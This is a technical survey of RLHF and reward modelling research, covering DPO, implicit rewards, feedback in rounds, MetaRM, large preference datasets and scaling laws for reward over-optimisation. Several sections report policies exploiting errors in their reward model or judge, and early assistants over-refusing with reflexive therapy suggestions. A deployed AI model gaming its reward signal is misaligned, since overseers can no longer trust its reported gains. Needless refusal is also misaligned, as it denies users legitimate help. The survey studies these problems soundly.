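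The KL penalty may explain why batches worked. The 2017 game agents had no such penalty, so they could move far from the behaviour people had judged. (A penalty would hardly have helped them, since they started by pressing buttons at random.) The over-optimisation experiment supports this, because policies trained on the same frozen reward model wrote good summaries under a strong penalty and nonsense under a weak one.

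But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Ziegler and colleagues used it in both versions and the online one still seemed to write better summaries. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares online and offline training on four datasets, including OpenAI's summaries. Online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence, and its best results were better than offline training's on every dataset. Both eventually made the policy worse.

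The other part of the explanation is probably that Stiennon and colleagues collected their feedback in batches rather than all up front. About 14,700 of the final comparisons, or 23%, included at least one summary from a policy already trained on an earlier reward model. More than 4,000 of these were between two summaries from a policy at a KL divergence of 19. The final policy of the same size ended at 18, so its reward model had already trained on summaries from a policy that had moved about as far. This was in effect online feedback with long delays, and Ibarz and colleagues had found that delays of several hours did no serious harm in Atari.

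It seems a frozen reward model can be good enough if the KL penalty keeps the policy near behaviour that people have judged, and if new batches of judgements cover more behaviour as the policy improves. The Pong agents had neither the penalty nor new batches of judgements.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Solving this for the reward gives

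reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The rest can go straight into the usual loss for comparisons, without first training a reward model. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved the probability of the rejected one. The implied rewards are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the preferred answer to the rejected one is 80%. Further training raises this chance by changing the policy's own probabilities.

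Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with about 6 billion parameters on the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They compared it with a policy trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues had used. GPT-4 judged the summaries against the reference summaries. On Reddit, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. They then gave both policies news articles without further training:

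| Sampling temperature | DPO win rate on news | PPO win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Temperature controls how randomly the policy chooses words. At 0, the policy always picks the most likely next token. DPO still outperformed PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without comparisons. But both policies did far worse on news than on Reddit, and their news summaries lost to the reference summaries most of the time. Rafailov and colleagues call this "initial evidence" that DPO generalises about as well as PPO. That description is fair, because they tested only one pair of datasets and a poorly tuned PPO run could also have produced the difference.

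### How well the implied reward ranks answers

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, because its formula gives a score for any answer. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared these implied rewards with ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons. On data like the training data, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implied reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst.

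One of their tests repeated the move from Reddit to news, and the ordinary reward model again ranked summaries more accurately. This is consistent with the win rates that Rafailov and colleagues found, because a policy must give a high probability to at least one good answer to write a good summary, but must give sensible scores even to answers it might never write to rank summaries well. PPO can also lose the advantage of a better reward model if the reinforcement learning goes badly.

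How well a reward ranks answers matters when developers use it to label new ones for further training. Lin and colleagues tested this on a small chat model that won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 after ordinary DPO. After two more rounds, it won 13.9% when the ordinary reward model labelled the answers and 11.1% when the implied one did.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implied rewards depend more on exact wording than the scores of ordinary reward models do. An ordinary reward model scores the language model's internal representation of an answer, which can be similar for two phrasings of the same idea. The implied reward is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so training it to favour "the landlord won't fix the fridge" may barely raise the score of "the owner refuses to repair the refrigerator",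 or may even lower it.

In experiments with six language models, Razin and colleagues found that implied rewards did worse than ordinary reward models when answers were paraphrased or translated. Implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. The result for changes of subject differs from the result on news, perhaps because news summaries differ from Reddit summaries in wording as well as subject. Which kind of reward generalises better seems to depend on whether the wording or the subject changes.

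Razin and colleagues also tested whether implied rewards are worse because the same model has to learn to write good answers, which can be harder than recognising them. The task was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implied reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than an ordinary reward model, although the policy behind it produced no correct routes.

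### New answers without new human feedback

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it can fail in another way. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start at a probability of 2%, and training lowers them to 1% and 0.1%. The loss falls, but 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared. In that study, which used a programmed reward, DPO with a weak KL penalty often produced badly formatted output on unfamiliar requests. A policy that trained on its own new outputs avoided this because it lost reward for each formatting error.

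Several studies have found that new answers help DPO too. In *LIONs* (2024), 10,000 new samples from the current policy gave about the same chat performance as 100,000 comparisons in a fixed dataset. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) reports that policies trained on a fixed dataset improved and then got worse, while training on the base model's own answers was more stable. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that repeated rounds of new answers gave a consistent advantage.

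However, "online" in this research often means only that the answers are new. In repeated rounds of DPO, a model trained on the original comparisons usually judges them, so people give no further feedback. This can save people a lot of work, but it also lets the policy exploit the judge's errors. *CroCo* (2026) found that online DPO stayed close to its starting performance while offline DPO improved, and attributes this to exploitation of the fixed reward model that scored the answers. New answers help only if the judge can score them correctly, which may eventually require people to compare some of them.

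### The same transfer with newer models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit to news with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They compared DPO with several other methods, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each prompt with a reward model and favours those above the group's average. All the training data in this comparison came from Reddit, and a language model judged the summaries against those written by people:

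| Model and training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation only | 60% | 36% |
| Llama, imitation then DPO | 85% | 38% |
| Llama, imitation then GRPO | 63% | 59% |
| OLMo, imitation only | 43% | 39% |
| OLMo, imitation then DPO | 41% | 40% |
| OLMo, imitation then GRPO | 51% | 43% |

With Llama, DPO gained 26 points on Reddit and only 2 on news, while GRPO gained 3 on Reddit and 23 on news. A large improvement on the source task can therefore be a poor predictor of improvement on the target task. The results for OLMo are less informative, since DPO did not help it even on Reddit, but they still do not support the idea, suggested by the 2023 result, that DPO transfers better than reinforcement learning.

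The imitation stage also had a large effect. When Karouzos and colleagues added human-written news summaries to that stage, but still used only Reddit comparisons, Llama's win rate on news rose from 38% to 69% with DPO and from 59% to 61% with GRPO, so DPO overtook GRPO. Much of DPO's poor transfer apparently came from the model's unfamiliarity with news summaries, which example summaries could fix without new comparisons.

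The researchers also had a larger model write news summaries and labelled these as better than the human-written ones. Training on this material raised Llama's win rate on news to 79% with DPO, 80% with GRPO and 83% with imitation alone. Part of the gain came from the overlap between training and test, because the win rate measured how often the policy's summaries were judged better than human-written ones, which the training data had labelled as worse. The policies also lost variety, giving very similar summaries when asked repeatedly about the same article.

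## Chat assistants with feedback collected in rounds

People ask chat assistants for recipes, legal letters and sometimes help with crimes, so the reward model has more to learn than one that only scores summaries. Developers also keep improving the assistant, and each new version writes answers unlike the ones people have already compared. Many developers therefore collect feedback in rounds, using the latest version each time.

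### Helpful and harmless answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with a language model that offered two answers at every turn. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest answer. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

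The researchers left it to the workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They checked how well workers wrote rather than how well they chose, and later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The comparisons came in three stages:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before any feedback | 44,000 | 42,000 |
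| Best-of-n with an early reward model, usually n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained on feedback, renewed about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. This is understandable, since refusing is often the best answer to a harmful request and the worst answer to an ordinary one. Training on both kinds of comparison solved most of the problem, especially for larger reward models.

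Another weakness of the harmlessness comparisons was that workers always continued with the more harmful answer, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Early policies recommended therapy in response to almost any sensitive remark. Bai and colleagues doubted that more comparisons of this kind would help, because a flat refusal already counts as harmless and is hard to improve on. They recommended asking workers to pick the best answer instead.

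### A formula for accuracy

Bai and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On the helpfulness comparisons, preference accuracy roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the paper elsewhere gives log(64) as about 4.2 and (log 10)/400 as about 1/174. Both are correct only for natural logarithms.

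Doubling D therefore adds 0.015 × 0.693 = 0.0104, or about 1 percentage point. A reader who assumed base-10 logarithms would get 0.015 × 0.301 = 0.0045, which is under half a point, and would underestimate the gain from extra feedback by more than half.

For the largest reward model, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.5% with 80,000 comparisons and 72.6% with 160,000. Raising the 71.5% by five points would take about 2.2 million comparisons, 28 times as many. The gain from doubling the data is almost the same as for summaries of Reddit posts, but the effect of model size differs. Doubling the number of parameters adds only half a point here, so matching the gain from doubling the comparisons would take a model 4.4 times as large.

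Accuracy was harder to predict when the researchers trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and several billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. Perhaps a much smaller reward model misses differences between summaries written by a model of that size.

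They also measured the effect of more data by tracking each reward model's accuracy during a single pass through the comparisons, instead of training a separate model on each amount of data. More importantly, the formula describes the effect of adding more comparisons of the same kind, and doesn't predict how accurate the reward model will be on answers from a policy that has since changed.

### Reward models from separate halves

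To see when a policy starts to exploit its reward model, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons from the first two stages in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other model only to check the policy's answers.

The two reward models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other one. Both had learned from the same kind of data, but the policy had been rewarded only for scoring well with one of them, so the gap is a sign of over-optimisation. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

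The researchers acknowledge that this test can miss errors that the two models share. In one example, their reward models scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections with subtle mistakes much higher than an honest "I don't know". Models trained on either half of the data would probably make this mistake. Splitting the data is an easy way to detect some over-optimisation, but agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the policy is good.

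A larger problem was that crowdworkers preferred later versions of the policy by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the predictions used existing conversations to which the policy added one answer, whereas in the crowdworkers' conversations, the policies being tested had also written the earlier turns.

The reward models generalised to some new policies. Nearly all the answers people compared came from models with 52 billion parameters, but policies less than a fiftieth of that size also improved when trained on the reward models' scores. Training was less stable for these small policies, probably because their answers were so different from the ones people had compared.

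### Renewed data against static data

Bai and colleagues thought that the reward models became unreliable at high scores because they had seen too few very good answers. Their remedy was to repeat three steps, about once a week:

1. Train the best policy they could and let crowdworkers talk to it.
2. Add the new comparisons to all the earlier ones and train a new reward model.
3. Train a new policy on that reward model, starting again from the original language model.

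Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they put several versions in front of the workers at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on the first two stages of data, but it had also been trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test of two policies trained only for helpfulness, with identical settings. One used 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. The other used the same total, about 15,000 from each of the three stages, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred it.

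This is good evidence that it matters which answers are compared, as well as how many. It is weaker evidence for renewing the policies weekly, because only a third of the mixture came from renewed policies and another third came from best-of-n. Bai and colleagues also point out that the workers had probably become better at the task by the later stages, so the newer comparisons may have been more accurate.

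Collecting fresh feedback in rounds has since become normal practice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a one-time algorithm. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of Meta's models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased how much people used the product. Over the project, the rate at which characters violated their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the developers changed the data, the reward models and the training methods together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fresh comparisons. Usage is also a doubtful measure of what people would prefer on reflection.

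### Llama 2's fourteen batches

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, describes feedback on a much larger scale. Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. For each comparison, they wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers.

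Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Their accuracy generally rose as more batches arrived, with larger models doing better on the same data, and it had not levelled off by the end. More than a million comparisons had evidently not exhausted what the reward models could learn. But the final accuracy looks disappointing for so much feedback, at 63.2% for helpfulness and 64.5% for safety. The breakdown by strength of preference explains why:

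| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

As the assistant improved, the share of near-ties rose sharply. Two good answers may differ only in tone or a minor detail, whereas two bad ones often have different faults. Annotators agree less about near-ties. Meta also deliberately made the task harder by asking annotators for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The average conversation in a comparison grew from 547 tokens to 1,008.

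Reward models from elsewhere did poorly on these comparisons. Two publicly available ones scored 53% and 54% on helpfulness, barely above chance, and GPT-4 scored 59%. Part of the reason may be that they had never trained on Llama 2's answers, but the many near-ties would have lowered any model's score. Meta's own helpfulness model reached 80% on a dataset from Stanford, so its 63.2% reflects the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the model. (Its training data included other people's public comparisons, so the 80% is not evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar task.)

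A model can also lose old skills when it is trained on new data. Meta trained the third version of its policy only on the best answers from the second, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding top answers from all the earlier versions largely fixed this. Robot experiments by McKinney and colleagues suggested that reward models also need examples from every stage of training.

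### How flat accuracy can hide progress

Bai and colleagues measured how the difficulty of the comparisons changed. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of the starting model's answers, 70% on answers chosen by best-of-n and 67% on answers from updated policies. They used the same reward model in all three tests, so the seven-point drop came entirely from the comparisons. Accuracy also fell when they kept only pairs of high-scoring answers. They give three possible reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to be close in quality.

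A made-up example based on Llama 2's helpfulness results shows how this can mislead. Suppose half the comparisons in an early round are clear and half are near-ties, and the reward model judges 80.7% of the clear ones and 54.7% of the near-ties correctly, for an overall accuracy of 67.7%. In a later round, only a quarter are clear. An unchanged reward model would now score 61.2%. One that had improved by 6.5 percentage points on both kinds would score 67.7% again, and its developers might conclude that the extra feedback had not helped.

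To avoid this, developers can test every reward model on the same earlier comparisons as well as on new ones. Meta made such a test possible by setting aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch and pooling them. It also helps to report results separately by strength of preference, and to report how often annotators agree, since their disagreement limits the accuracy any reward model can reach.

*Llama 2* also argues that, other things being equal, making the reward model more accurate directly improves the assistant. This is plausible when developers keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, but the robot policies of Tien and colleagues failed despite very accurate reward models. Meta's report adds the more careful claim that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most.

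### Adapting a reward model without new labels

Collecting fresh comparisons is slow and expensive. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to keep a reward model useful after the policy had changed, using only the original comparisons. They had noticed that, as training continued, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. The policy then has little to learn from, because no answer scores much better than another.

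MetaRM retrains the reward model with a method similar to the meta-learning that Hejna and Sadigh used for robots. It repeats four steps:

1. Take several answers to each prompt from the current policy and measure how far apart their scores are. Nobody labels these answers.
2. Make a trial change to the reward model's weights that spreads the scores further apart.
3. Calculate the usual loss on the original human comparisons, using the trial weights.
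4. Work out which change would reduce that loss, and apply it to the weights from before the trial.

The trial weights are θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ), where θ is the current weights, J is the spread of the new scores and η is the step size. The final update gives the weights θ − α∇L(θ′), where L is the loss on the old comparisons and α is the size of this second step.

According to Dou and colleagues, this gives more weight to old comparisons that help to tell the new answers apart. Suppose some old comparisons are about politeness and others are about correct arithmetic. If the current policy is always polite but sometimes gets sums wrong, the arithmetic comparisons are more useful, and the reward model learns more from them.

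The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons. After each round, people compared the policy with its starting point on 100 prompts. The policy won this often, with ties counted separately:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
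| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

A four-point fall on only 100 prompts could easily be chance, but performance fell in the last round of all three tasks, and GPT-4's judgements showed the same pattern. On Anthropic's data, the reward was still rising in the fourth round even though the policy had stopped improving. The developers therefore needed outside judgements to know when to stop, which Dou and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

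The policy from the best round also beat an ordinary policy trained with PPO. However, the MetaRM policies had three or four rounds of training, which could explain some of the advantage. Accuracy on the original comparisons was about the same with MetaRM as with ordinary training, so accuracy again failed to reflect a difference that mattered to the policy.

The main weakness is that step 2 rewards any spread in the scores, even if the better answers don't score highest. If the current policy's answers differ mainly in length, the method could give more weight to old comparisons that favoured long answers and make that bias worse. It can probably get more out of old feedback for a few rounds, but people still have to provide any judgements that the old feedback lacks.

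### Fifteen million votes

Researchers have also looked for much larger supplies of comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They paired answers to the same question, treated the one with more net votes as preferred, and obtained about 15 million comparisons. They then trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and tested them on other datasets as training continued. The effect of more data depended on both the ability and the size of the model:

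| Ability | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting planted errors, and off-topic or incomplete answers | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Recognising correct answers in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved on all six tests |
| Predicting the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

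The improvements are encouraging for generalisation because the test questions came from outside StackExchange. In a smaller trial with 800,000 comparisons, a reward model trained only on the site's mathematics board did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on the whole site. A model can evidently learn something about good answers in general from votes on proofs and equations. The source still mattered, because the same number of comparisons from Reddit or Quora gave worse results on every benchmark.

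Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the lack of progress on preferences. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. More data steadily improved accuracy on the shorter answers without lowering it on the longer ones, so the model relied less on length. This is an improvement, but it puts the model at a disadvantage on a test whose annotators like long answers.

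This can only be part of the explanation. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most preference tests, but extra training data still brought no improvement. The correction hardly affected results on the one test that used carefully trained annotators, and those results were also flat. Voters on a technical site may want different things from the people who made the test comparisons, in which case more votes would not help.

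The 15 million votes were more useful as preparation for training on other comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model after training on three smaller datasets, without and with the votes first, corrected for style:

| Further comparisons | Mathematics | Code | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 69.9% → 77.2% | 60.8% → 69.3% | 64.8% → 66.7% |
| 100,000 | 72.8% → 78.2% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 65.1% → 66.9% |
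| 800,000 | 79.4% → 83.0% | 72.2% → 73.5% | 68.1% → 68.9% |

The votes helped most with the smallest dataset. However, 800,000 comparisons without the votes gave better results on all three measures than 7,000 with them. Developers who can get many comparisons suited to their purpose probably gain more from those than from millions of general ones.

### Checking comparisons or adding more

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them. People verified a small part. The rest was checked by language models, guided by examples of those human decisions, and by reward models trained along the way.

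In an experiment on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting dataset gave no improvement, in contrast to the steady gain per doubling in Anthropic's formula. Checked comparisons kept improving the reward model as their number grew, and about 290,000 were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Extra comparisons seem to help only if their labels are good enough.

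How carefully people judged each comparison also mattered. In one test, the starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding comparisons checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when the annotators also had guidelines for each comparison, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. Filtering by language models alone, without human examples to guide them, added only 0.1 points.

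The finished 8-billion-parameter model improved on the group's earlier models of the same size in almost every ability. The score for judging whether an answer follows precise instructions rose from 42.5 to 66.2, for factual accuracy from 69.9 to 84.6, and for mathematics from 62.8 to 77.6. Safety, which had little room to improve, rose from 93.3 to 96.7. Reasoning models were still better at judging difficult reasoning and code. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 90 on reasoning and 100 on code, compared with 76 and 79 for the new reward model.

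Accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 62.2% to 77.3% on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the public website that *WorldPM* had used for one of its flat results. So reward models can get much better at this with the right data. The public datasets may have included comparisons from similar users, which would make the test easier than predicting the preferences of an unfamiliar group. The language model also had a large effect. With the same 26 million comparisons and number of parameters, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks and one built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3.

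A reward model that works from written criteria may need far fewer examples. *CDRRM* (2026) trained one language model to write a rubric for each comparison and another to judge the answers by it. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which make the judge's task much simpler. But the rubrics may also limit how accurate the judge can become, because a judge that follows a rubric closely will miss anything it leaves out that people care about.

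## How many comparisons support how much optimisation

Developers of chat assistants rarely find out how far they could have trained a policy on the comparisons they had. Researchers can measure this limit if a program gives the feedback, because they can then vary the number of comparisons while keeping everything else fixed.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They generated pairs of answers to the kind of instructions InstructGPT was built for, and marked the answer the gold model scored higher as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models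 and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers had really improved.

They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and measured how far each had moved the policy by its KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Drawing 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9, and drawing 60,000 gives 10.0. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

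best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/4β, where the divergence is α²/4β². If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 with a divergence of 6.25 (an n of about 1,400) and falls back to zero at a divergence of 25. Halving β would double the maximum gain and quadruple the divergence at the peak.

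Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same divergence can be a lot of optimisation with one method and little with another. Methods such as DPO train without a separate reward model, but they can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

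Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall alone. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, selecting for a high score would partly select for noise. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, the true reward would rise half as much as the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado answer −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Out of 30,000, the reward model's top answer described a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The experiment can't detect the gold model's own mistakes.

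Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds for Reddit summaries, stopping training sooner might have worked as well there as the strong penalty did.

### More comparisons, repeated comparisons and fresh ones

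Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. After 2,000 comparisons the average loss was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer the same score. To test whether the models just needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The loss was 0.684, and the gold score of the selected answers did not change. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and clearly improved the answers, so the models needed new data rather than more training. Larger reward models did not need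 noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, but Gao and colleagues say that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this, so it may be peculiar to their set-up.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. In these experiments, which compared only two policy sizes, the quality of the reward model determined how much optimisation was safe, and the larger policy did not reach that limit sooner.

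Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the value of collecting feedback in rounds. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

β × d × log k.

Four rounds would add 1.39 × β × d, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption. The formula can't hold for many rounds, since the predicted gain would grow without limit as the steps shrink. But it fits experience with chat assistants, where crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on fresh comparisons to one trained on the same number of old ones.

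### Why the number of comparisons isn't enough

The curves are averages over many prompts and answers. In the worst case, a policy can stay bad however many comparisons its developers collect. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for the simple case where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. In its example, which has four possible answers, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one.

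Suppose people compare three answers thousands of times, but a fourth answer appears in only one comparison, against the best of the three. Its true reward is 1 point lower than the best answer's, so it has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the best-fitting reward model gives it the top score, because no other comparison includes it. The policy then always picks it and loses 1 point. The average loss is 0.27 points, and thousands more comparisons of the other three answers would not reduce it.

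The remedy is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each score, with a large penalty for answers that the comparisons cover poorly. In the same four-answer problem, Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of a policy trained this way shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. As the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500 in their simulation, the fitted reward came closer to the true one where there was data, but only the policy trained with the penalty improved.

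This guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy. They don't have to cover every bad answer, because the penalty steers the policy away from unfamiliar ones. But if nobody has compared any excellent answers, the penalty steers the policy away from those too. Zhu and colleagues point out that keeping a chat model close to its starting policy is a rough form of the same caution. However, this method treats all movement away from the starting policy alike, whether or not people have judged answers in that direction.

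### The square-root-log law

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory starts with a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards vary independently along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each answer has a probability p of being suitable. Someone chooses M pairs of answers to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The policy then uses the results to pick a suitable answer, and must stay within a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that ignores the rewards. Its average gain over the starting policy is at most

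σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Since the formula takes the smaller of two quantities, the proof consists of two separate limits.

The divergence is one limit on how much a policy can raise the average reward. The starting policy ignores rewards, so the rewards of its answers follow the bell curve. A policy can raise the average only by moving probability onto high-reward answers, which quickly become rare as the reward increases. About 1 answer in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, but only about 1 in 32,000 is at least four above. By a standard inequality from information theory, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, where K is the divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), so doubling it takes four times the divergence in this model, even for a policy that knows every true reward.

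The number of comparisons sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because rewards are independent, the results contain no information about any other answer, so picking an answer outside the comparisons brings no gain on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the current prompt, and the policy can at most pick the best of them. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Setting N to 2pM gives the formula.

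This second limit would hold even if each comparison revealed the exact rewards of both answers. The growth is slow because excellent answers are rare, not because the labels contain mistakes or are fitted poorly. Someone has to look at many more answers to find one slightly better than the best so far.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit. They pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair to get a full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this would rank 774 answers. If the labels are noisy, they rank each answer by its share of wins. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large M and K this method reaches at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper limit.

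The quantity p measures how far feedback carries across prompts. Every answer that people have compared is useful for every prompt if p is 1, but only one in a thousand is if p is 0.001. The upper limit depends on p and M only through their product, so making feedback relevant to ten times as many prompts raises the limit as much as collecting ten times the feedback. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.5σ if p is 1, 3.3σ if p is 0.01 and 1.5σ if p is 0.0001. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure and did not estimate it.

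The formula implies that a developer should increase K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller divergence wastes some of the feedback, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, whose divergence is close to log n − 1, the useful n grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair guarantees growth in proportion to the square root of that number.

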